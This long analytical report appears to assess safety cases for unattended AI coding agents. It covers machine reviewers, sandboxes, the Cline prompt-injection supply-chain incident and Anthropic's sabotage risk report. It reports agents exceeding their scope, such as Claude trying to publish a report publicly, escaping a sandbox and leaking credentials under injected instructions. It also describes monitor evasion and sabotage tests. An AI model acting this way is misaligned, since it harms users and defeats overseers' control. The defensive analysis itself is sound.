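Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request naming the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same 24 actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's reviewer fell from 67% to 8%, and it blocked 2% of authorised actions instead of 42%. When the three agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real operator would have to know in advance which restrictions would matter.

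The starting figure of 67% differs from 13 in 24 because the researchers submitted the same actions more than once, and the reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24 in three rounds. Anyone citing a catch rate for a machine reviewer should therefore repeat the test.

In a related test with nine models, stating the rules lowered the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool output lowered it further to 2%. Without the stated rules, tool output didn't help. Withholding tool output to protect against prompt injection may therefore raise the miss rate more when the operator has written a precise request.

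Ji and colleagues had found a higher miss rate in April. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined, or 70%, and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones. Their tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the results don't contradict the 17% from ordinary work. The November test also included too few actions to show whether the reviewer has improved. The agent may have improved more. A newer model submitted 24 out-of-scope actions to the reviewer, compared with 91 in April, although the two teams labelled actions differently.

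Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so even an attended session depends more on what the operator wrote at the start.

Even a restriction that the operator states can be lost, because the reviewer finds it by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may remove the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that has to hold throughout.

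### Evidence from later use and outside tests

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But developers chose their own modes, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and all 63 were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally harmful. This could happen if attempts that the reviewer blocked also caused sessions to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

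The manual sessions may also have included many actions that users' own rules allowed without a prompt. Users in auto mode could still watch, interrupt and answer questions, so the 2.4% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in unattended sessions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Among them, the reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

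Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for such attacks could be up to about 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%.

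It is hard to credit the reviewer with this result, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against them was 0.09%. The test supports a claim about the model and its safeguards together, but it gives little evidence of what auto mode adds. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and calls Anthropic's claims about it big.

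### When the reviewer refuses and nobody is there

After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. In one incident inside Anthropic, the upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

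In the March design, Claude Code ended a headless run when it needed to ask someone and nobody was available. Anthropic has since changed this. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working, and the November documentation says the same. Headless runs start in manual mode unless the user selects another mode, and manual mode without an approver refuses every call that needs approval.

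Both the old and the new behaviour prevent the blocked action, but they leave the system in different states. Suppose an agent is moving a project's data to a new storage service overnight. It pauses the hourly backup, copies the data, switches the application to the new service and tries to delete the old copy. It would then restart the backup as its last step, but the reviewer refuses the deletion because it was not part of the request.

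The refusal protects the old copy, which may be the only complete one. Under the March design, two more blocked attempts would have ended the process, and the backup would have stayed paused until somebody noticed. Under the current design, the agent can skip the deletion, restart the backup and leave a note, but whether it does so depends on the model.

Letting the run continue also removes the limit on refusals, which Anthropic described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user doesn't want. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. Attempts at the same action aren't independent, so the real figures should be lower, but the reviewer's verdicts did vary across Yang and colleagues' repeated rounds. An author who wants to restore the limit could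 attach a script that counts refusals and ends the run.

The approval model can refuse harmless actions. If it blocks 0.4% of them at random, a run with 250 reviewed actions has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way, but an assurance case for unattended use still needs a claim that a refusal at any step leaves the system in an acceptable state. Testers could support that claim by refusing each step in turn during trial runs and checking the resulting state.

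The reviewer can also fail to answer, for example because its request times out. Anthropic says Claude Code then refuses the action. One exception is the final check on a sub-agent. If the reviewer is unavailable for that check, the sub-agent's report arrives with a note to verify the work. Since early November, Anthropic has also offered a deny-and-continue setting for terminal sessions, so that they don't stall after the operator leaves.

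A broken reviewer can look good if the system fails closed. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's normal reviewer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but mistaken blocks on 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treated every refusal as a block. An overnight run with this reviewer would be well protected from dangerous commands but would get very little done.

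In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode's reviewer was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can enforce this with a rule that prompts them before particular commands run, even in auto mode. In a headless run with no way to ask, those commands don't run, so the agent can prepare a production change overnight, but a person has to approve it in the morning.

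Anthropic offers auto mode for headless runs, but the set-ups it suggested in September for unattended work didn't rely on that mode. For automated pipelines, Anthropic suggested permitting an exact list of commands and refusing everything else that needs approval. For fully unattended runs, it suggested bypassing the permission checks, including the reviewer, and running the agent in a container or another isolated environment.

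## Codex Auto-review and overnight runs: limiting what the agent can reach

When a developer runs an agent in an isolated container with the permission checks off, the safety argument is that the agent can't do much harm whatever it tries. This argument suits unattended sessions because it doesn't depend on a human or machine recognising dangerous actions.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* split an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and machine reviewers reduce the likelihood, and containment limits the damage. Codex uses a sandbox and a machine reviewer, and OpenAI's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much its safety depends on each.

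### What the sandbox enforces

OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask before going further. Read-only mode lets Codex inspect files. Workspace-write mode also lets it edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there, and full access removes the limits.

The operating system enforces the limits on each command Codex runs, and any program the command starts inherits them. A prompt injection can therefore change what the model attempts, but it can't remove these limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and some parts of the project folder stay read-only, including the version history and Codex's own settings. If the agent could edit those, it might destroy the record needed to undo its work or loosen the rules for its next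 run.

Some tasks need the network only at the start, to download other software. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex handles this with a set-up phase that has network access and any passwords the user has supplied. Codex removes the passwords before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them. The agent then works offline unless the user has chosen otherwise.

### Reviewing only what crosses the boundary

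OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. When a Codex agent needs to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, the second agent normally receives the output of the first agent's tools, so a prompt injection in that output can reach it.

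OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own staff's use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the work and on the sandbox settings.

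These numbers show how rarely Codex interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous requests, its score in one of OpenAI's tests, there would have been about 7.75 dangerous requests, and the reviewer would have missed fewer than one. This estimate leaves out the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed, 93% of the total, for which safety depended on the sandbox and the model's behaviour.

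### The three requests that need a user

If nobody is there to answer the three remaining requests, the outcome depends on how the run started. If a developer leaves an ordinary Codex session open overnight with Auto-review on, each request waits until morning. The denied action doesn't run, but the task stays unfinished. If such stops occur at random in 3 of every 10,000 actions, a run of 1,000 actions has a 26% chance of at least one stop.

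OpenAI's *Automations* describes scheduled runs as unattended. They use the approval policy "never", under which Codex never asks for approval, unless the organisation forbids that policy. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer then has nothing to review. In workspace-write mode, a call that needs the network or changes files outside the workspace fails unless the user has written a rule that permits the command. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that when a non-interactive run can't present a new approval request, the action that needs approval also fails, and Codex returns the error to the workflow that started the run.

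Codex therefore fails closed at the boundary. Had OpenAI's 10,000 actions come from scheduled runs in workspace-write mode, all 720 boundary crossings would have failed:

| | Manual approval | Auto-review with a user | Scheduled run, policy "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox | 9,280 | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Requests that reach a person | 720 | 3 | 0 |
| Run outside the sandbox | Those the person approves | 713 | 0 |
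| Fail at the boundary | Those the person refuses | 7 | 720 |

Most of the 720 were probably harmless, so the scheduled run would get less done. But its assurance case would need evidence that the sandbox holds and that the agent can't do serious harm inside it, instead of a catch rate for the reviewer.

The approval policy "never" has the opposite effect when the user selects full access, because the sandbox no longer blocks any actions and nobody reviews them. OpenAI warns that such runs carry elevated risk. An assurance case should therefore state both the sandbox mode and the approval policy.

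Where Auto-review operates, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. An agent could still keep trying after denials, collecting up to nine in every 50 reviews, as long as no three were in a row. Claude Code has a similar limit but no longer applies it in headless runs. If Codex's reviewer times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run.

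### How OpenAI tested the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review mainly on synthetic cases, because ordinary work at OpenAI contains few dangerous actions:

| Test | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
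| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of whole agent runs | 96.1% |

Of its two prompt injection results, OpenAI presents the 99.3% more prominently and puts the 90.2% in a footnote. It says the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be a good reason to relabel those cases and recalculate the rate. Until somebody does, an assurance case that covers deletion should use 90.2%.

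The MonitoringBench figure counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any of its actions. If an agent leaked a file in its third action and the reviewer rejected only its ninth, the run would still count as caught. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, so it is hard to judge how much of each figure is due to chance.

OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, given how readily people approve prompts.

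Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), OpenAI revised one of its review checks in October after two internal coding runs were not stopped automatically.

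### Data can leave through a permitted route

The containment argument assumes that whoever writes the assurance case knows everything the agent can reach. Anthropic's account of its own products includes several examples where this assumption was wrong.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A filter let the virtual machine contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the data through because the destination was on the approved list.

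Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It now treats an approved address as permission to use every function available there. An author who writes "the agent can contact only one service" should therefore also list what anybody can do through that service.

A second case is better evidence for containment. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat attempts. A reviewer that looks for conflicts with the user's wishes would have found none, since the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

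Users can also undo these limits themselves. OpenAI found a configuration file that always allowed one command, which started another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. Outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now loads such settings only after the user agrees, but it never asks for agreement in a headless run.

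Anthropic reports that standard isolation software held in every deployment it describes, but that the parts it built itself failed. An assurance case can therefore draw on the standard components' long record, but its author has to test the custom parts and settings separately.

Stronger isolation can also make problems harder to notice. The virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to watch their computers. Administrators can export logs afterwards, which allows offline monitoring but not a live response. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar use of logs in the company's internal use of Codex. When security software reports something unusual, another AI agent examines the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

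The larger difficulty is that agents need access to do useful work. Code that Claude runs for users of Anthropic's chat service stays in a temporary container, where it can damage very little but also can't reach the user's own files. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected a year earlier. Containment can't show that an agent with that much access is harmless. Some boundaries also fail. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to complete a task, and in 2026 some agents under test reached real systems.

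### Reviewing the code in the morning

An agent can work overnight without changing the main code. It edits a separate copy of the project and leaves its changes as a pull request, a proposal that somebody can read and then merge or reject.

In an OpenAI example, Codex repairs code after automated tests fail. The job that runs Codex has read-only access to the shared repository and saves Codex's edits as a file. A second job, which doesn't run Codex, can write to the repository. It applies the edits to a new branch and opens a pull request, with a note asking for review before merging. Codex can't bypass that review by merging its own work, because its job never has the necessary permission.

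In many projects, opening a pull request also starts automated tests. These tests run the new code before anyone has read it, so they need their own sandbox.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this arrangement at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. An engineer there started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. His team uses such agents to study errors in its driving software, run experiments and improve measured performance. Auto mode reviews the agents' actions, and engineers also prohibit the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. The example shows that the arrangement is practical. However, Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic, which sells the product, and doesn't report how many such pull requests Nuro rejects or later regrets accepting.

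Morning review also takes time. In Anthropic's main code repository, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) raised the same problem at OpenAI and proposed automated code review as part of the solution.

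The Claude Code team, which works in a separate repository, has already moved most of the reading to machines. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the steps. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent examines the changes before the pull request is opened. Further agents then look for bugs and security flaws, and unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's employees usually get the change first, and the team can switch it off or reverse it.

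From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reversals may still have risen. For example, if the team had reversed 50 of 1,000 pull requests in June, and the volume then doubled while the share fell by 40%, it would have reversed 60 of 2,000 in September. These figures also exclude flaws that nobody has noticed.

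Anyone writing an assurance case for overnight work can't assume that "review before merging" means review by a person. If the case relies on human review, the project's rules have to require it for every change the agent makes. The writer would also need to know what share of problems reviewers catch in finished code, which neither Nuro's example nor the Claude Code team's figures show.

### Effects that review comes too late to undo

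Review of the finished work can prevent only the effects that wait for it. An agent may have done other things during the run:

| Effect of the run | What somebody can do in the morning |
|---|---|
| Edits in a separate copy of the code | Reject the pull request |
| Deleted files | Restore them, if a copy exists |
| Wrong records in a live database | Restore a backup, although people may already have acted on the wrong records |
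| A message to a customer | Send a correction |
| A leaked password | Replace it, but not reverse what somebody did with it overnight |
| Leaked customer data | Limit further damage, but not make the data secret again |

The pull request may also show no sign of a problem. An agent could repair the failing tests correctly but, while doing so, follow a prompt injection and send customer data to an attacker. The reviewer would see a good repair and merge it. The log may not reveal the leak either, because Anthropic says that such a leak appears there only as a successful, authorised request.

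The engineers Vorwerck interviewed make a similar distinction in attended work. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, approves each action by hand when Claude is working on production systems. An unattended agent has nobody to review these actions, so its sandbox would have to block them or its tools would have to save them as drafts.

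An assurance case for an overnight run could list every effect the agent can have before morning and show, for each one, that the sandbox prevents it, that somebody can reverse it in time, or that people would tolerate it. Claude Cowork has a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, though an agent could presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense. For a reversible effect, the evidence should include a trial in which somebody restores the data.

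Some effects also carry over to the next run, because scheduled agents often keep notes or other files between sessions. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in one of these files will load again each time the agent starts. A reviewer who reads only the pull request wouldn't find it. Starting each night from a clean copy would remove the injection, along with any legitimate notes that nobody had checked and saved.

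## The Cline release of February 2026: an agent that strangers could instruct

Another argument for an agent's safety is that it does what its operator asked. In an attended session, the operator's messages contain the request, and Claude Code's machine reviewer relies on them to decide what the user has authorised. But an automated pipeline may start an agent in response to text that anyone can write. The company behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, ran such a pipeline from December 2025 to February 2026, and it probably led to an unauthorised release of Cline's software.

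### What happened

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, a website where anybody with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an automated job that started Claude to analyse and respond to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start a run and that Claude could execute shell commands without a person approving them.

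The job inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt alongside Cline's own instructions, so a stranger could give Claude instructions by writing them in the title. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes testing this on a copy of the project. Claude followed the planted instructions in every attempt.

Claude's job held no release credentials and couldn't change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with another job that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled Claude's job could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job, whose credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

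Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach Cline. He made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. These included a token, a kind of password, for publishing on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript software. Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

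At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads, which is close to normal traffic. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The number of people affected is unknown, since one person or automated system can download a package many times.

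Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install silently because it can run commands and stay active in the background. Plate rates the impact as low because the release never started OpenClaw's background service. Cline says nobody accessed user data.

### Which links in the chain are established

| Link | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers could instruct the agent | Cline's account and the job's published settings | Established |
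| Somebody tried to on 28 January | A hostile issue in a public archive of GitHub activity | Established |
| Somebody altered the nightly job's cache | Unusual failures of that job from 31 January to 3 February | Likely |
| The intruder got the npm token this way | The order of events, and an anonymous claim to hold working credentials | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Somebody published version 2.3.0 with that token | Cline's account and npm's records | Established |

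Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the hostile issue after it was deleted. He attributes both the issue and the release to one unknown person, probably a bug hunter who had found Khan's tests in a public repository. He expresses high confidence in this attribution, but his evidence for who opened the issue is much better than his evidence for who published the release. Khan has denied owning the account that opened the issue. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way into the cache but does not claim to know that the intruder used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

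Press reports tend to treat unconfirmed details of the attack as settled. The Hacker News (2026) presents Khan's predicted attack as what happened. Krebs on Security (2026) repeats a security company's account in which the altered package went out through the nightly job. But Likhith examined npm's records and found that a user account had published version 2.3.0 by hand, outside Cline's usual automated route, which fits a stolen token better than a release through the nightly job.

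In an assurance case, the claim that the agent acted only on Cline's instructions would have been unsupported from 21 December, even if the token later turned out to have leaked some other way.

### Where a person could have stepped in

If a maintainer had been approving Claude's shell commands, they could have refused the first one. But it would have looked like a routine request to install a helper package, and the approval prompt wouldn't have shown the code that the package ran. Anthropic's testers blocked few clearly dangerous commands, so a maintainer probably wouldn't have done much better here. Cline had also introduced the agent to save its maintainers this kind of work.

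Noticing the issue would have taken luck. According to Bargury's timeline, an account opened it at 7:51 p.m. Pacific time on 27 January (28 January in UTC). About five minutes later, the same account closed it and retitled it "user error". Anyone who read the list of issues the next morning would have seen little cause for alarm.

The failures in the nightly job were a better opportunity. They continued for several days, and a maintainer who understood them would have had two weeks to replace the token. But nightly jobs fail for many harmless reasons, and Khan recognised the pattern because he had written a tool that produces it.

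The most realistic chances to prevent the attack were reading Khan's first report and testing the old token, neither of which required watching the agent. The report arrived almost four weeks before the hostile issue, and Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline, and he passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all, but it had relied on a management page that listed no active tokens. It now requires a test of the actual credential.

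Cline had human approval for ordinary releases, and it told Khan that this had reduced its exposure. But anyone who held the token could publish to npm directly, without that approval.

An automatic monitor at StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes of its release because it lacked the usual proof of where it had been built. If Cline had withdrawn it then, about 120 copies would have been downloaded instead of 4,000, assuming downloads were spread evenly over time. But it was 3:40 a.m. in California, so Cline would have needed either someone on call with the authority to withdraw the release or a rule that withdrew it automatically.

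### Limits that work with nobody present

Cline had partly separated the agent from the release credentials by giving the credentials to a different job, but the two jobs shared a cache, which defeated the separation. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises turning off all caching in jobs that publish software, and Cline has done so. Khan also recommends publishing test versions under a separate name, with credentials that can't publish the main product. Anyone who claims that an agent is separate from a secret should therefore check the storage that jobs share as well as the permissions of the agent's own job.

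A short-lived token would have expired by 17 February. Plate found that Cline had already adopted temporary credentials issued for each release, but had apparently not disabled the old tokens. Cline now uses only temporary credentials. These wouldn't stop an intruder who can run code inside the release job, since they could publish while the job is running.

Claude's job had read-only access to Cline's code, but that restriction didn't cover the shell, which let Claude run programs on the machine. Without a shell, Claude couldn't have installed the package in Khan's test. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

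Even an agent that can only read files may leak them. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's GitHub version of Claude Code ran shell commands in a sandbox but ran its file-reading tool outside the sandbox. In a lab test, planted text led Claude to read out the secret key the job used to access the model. Anthropic fixed the flaw six days after Microsoft reported it.

Microsoft also saw a stranger use an issue to make another project's agent propose a change containing malicious code. According to Microsoft's list of its tools, that agent could search files, read them and open pull requests. The damage depended on whether a person or another automated job merged the change, so the project still needed a reliable review.

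Restricting who can start a run would have kept out the person who opened the hostile issue. By default, only people with permission to change a project can start Anthropic's GitHub version of Claude Code. In November 2025, a month before Cline set up its agent, Anthropic's *Security* labelled the setting that admits other users "RISKY" and reserved it for jobs with extremely limited permissions. Cline used this setting and also gave its agent a shell. Anthropic was less careful in one of its own example configurations, which also let any GitHub user start a run, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026).

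An agent that only maintainers can start can't answer the public by itself. This restriction can also fail. *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in the code that checked who was starting Claude. The code trusted any GitHub app, whatever the app's permissions, so an outsider could create one and use it to start a run.

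Even when an authorised person starts the run, the agent may read text from somebody else. For example, a maintainer might apply a label that tells Claude to work on an issue, and Claude would then read the issue's comments. Claude Code for GitHub has a cutoff intended to exclude text written after the maintainer's authorisation. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports a way for a less trusted user to move that cutoff and get later text into the run.

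### A claim about who may give instructions

An assurance case for an unattended agent needs to state who can instruct it, including people who can do so only by writing something it will read. For an agent that sorts public issues, this part of the case might run:

1. Only the maintainers can change the agent's task, tools and settings.
2. Anyone can open an issue, and the agent may follow instructions in it.
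3. Whatever the issue contains, the agent can only add labels from a fixed list.
4. Wrong labels are tolerable, because a maintainer can correct them later.

Under line 2, a prompt injection may succeed, so the case doesn't depend on the model recognising one. A tester could check line 3 by taking the agent's place, with the same tools and permissions, and trying to do something other than add a label. Cline draws a similar lesson, that giving a model a shell in a job that reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. An author can therefore ask whether letting any stranger use the agent's tools directly would be acceptable, which it plainly wasn't for Cline's agent.

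Records of sessions started by trusted developers can't support lines 2 and 3. They show how often the agent makes mistakes while working for people who want the project to succeed, whereas a stranger can choose the input most likely to cause harm and keep trying. Even at the 0.09% attack success rate measured against Anthropic's latest models, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success, and opening an issue is free. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can learn from failures, which could make later attempts more dangerous.

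An attended session can also have this problem, because a developer's agent reads files and web pages that other people wrote. But the developer chooses the task and can say whether a surprising action was part of it. Cline's agent could consult only its prompt, which already contained the stranger's text. A machine reviewer that treated the whole prompt as the operator's message could have concluded that the operator had authorised the installation.

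Current guidance focuses mostly on limiting what such text can cause. Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an automated job may have at most two of three capabilities: reading untrusted input, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Cline's agent had all three, counting the shared cache. Microsoft also suggests telling the model that issue text is data and never an instruction, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks.

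OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* recommends limiting who can start Codex, preferably by requiring trusted events or explicit approvals, and checking issues for hidden text before Codex reads them. It also advises running Codex as the last step in a job, so that later steps don't inherit anything it changed. That last precaution wouldn't have been enough in Cline's case, because the altered files reached a different job.

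The companies that give this advice have had trouble following it. The flaw Underhill describes also exposed Anthropic's repository for the GitHub version of Claude Code, from which other projects load the software. Worty and Madder reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (November 2026) that a weakness in OpenAI's automated issue labeller had let them gain control over how the official Codex package is published.

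## Anthropic's risk reports: a written case that relied on staff noticing

Nobody was watching Cline's issue-sorting agent, but Anthropic's staff work with Claude all day. In 2025, Anthropic published an assurance case arguing, in part, that some of them would notice if the model tried to do serious damage inside the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the case twice. Its agents now do more of their work with nobody present, and the latest version relies mostly on other models to detect such attempts.

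### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assess Claude Opus 4, one of the company's most capable models that summer. They ask how likely the model is to contribute to a later catastrophe through harmful actions of its own, which they call sabotage. For example, it might do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide a weakness in code for later models to use, or keep unauthorised copies of itself running on Anthropic's computers. They leave out cases where a person intends the harm. They conclude that the risk is very low but not negligible, mainly because of three claims:

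1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it has to work by itself for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when somebody instructs it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic supports the first claim partly with everyday failures, such as wrong two-digit arithmetic and calls to software functions that don't exist. For the second, it used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to secretly complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one while another model watches. Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time, and it always revealed the harmful task when it wrote out its reasoning. Anthropic bases the third claim largely on an audit for bad behaviour in many simulated situations. It adds that Opus 4 might still do something clearly wrong in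 rare, isolated circumstances.

A plan with many steps gives an unreliable model many chances to make mistakes, and if the model can't hide its reasoning, somebody will probably be able to see them. Anthropic therefore considered the argument strong when applied to long plans and weaker when applied to single harmful actions.

### Who would notice

Anthropic's employees mostly used Claude interactively in 2025. They reported odd behaviour through feedback buttons and internal chat channels, and tended to be more careful in the first days of a new model. Anthropic expected this ordinary use to be "one of the main ways" it would learn that a model had attempted sabotage.

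Anthropic relied much less on approval prompts. Most employees let Claude Code change code and run some commands without asking. Claude Code still showed them unusual commands for approval, but Anthropic judged their review to be weak. It made this judgment a year before its experiment with 1,053 testers.

An approver protects only the session they are in, whereas an employee who notices and reports strange behaviour may lead Anthropic to investigate the model, which protects every other session too. Staff therefore don't have to attend every session for the argument to hold, but they must attend enough of them, and the model must behave in roughly the same way when nobody is there.

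Suppose a model misbehaves 20 times, 90% of its work happens in sessions that a person attends, and that person notices and reports one in ten of the instances that occur there. Each instance then has a 9% chance of being reported, and the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or 85%. If people attend only 10% of the work, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

The other condition, consistent behaviour, is harder to check. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 did extremely poorly at evading intermittent checks under the conditions most like real use. It was somewhat better at misbehaving selectively when there was an obvious difference between monitored and unmonitored work.

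Anthropic also used a model to monitor 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. Out of roughly 50,000 actions a week, it passed about ten to a researcher. In a test on invented records of subtle attacks, the monitor caught half of the attacks at a setting that raised false alarms on about 0.1% of internal traffic. In real use, it caught some but not all of the actions that users clearly hadn't intended. All the known cases were harmless.

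Anthropic didn't treat any of this as sufficient. For unauthorised copies of a model running inside the company, it rated monitoring as only a "weak" mitigating factor and gave more weight to the model's limited ability and apparent lack of motive.

### When the argument would lapse

The pilot lists thirteen premises, each with an example of something that would put it in doubt. These are defeaters that Anthropic wrote down in advance. Five of them bear on how much people can see or how quickly the models change:

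| Premise | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | In one such area, models do nearly all the important work, and no expert regularly reviews it in enough depth to spot serious problems |
| Many forms of monitoring make the model's behaviour visible | A new model works in a setting where sabotage is a clear possibility, and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what it does |
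| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit | A newly trained model goes into broad use, even if only inside Anthropic |
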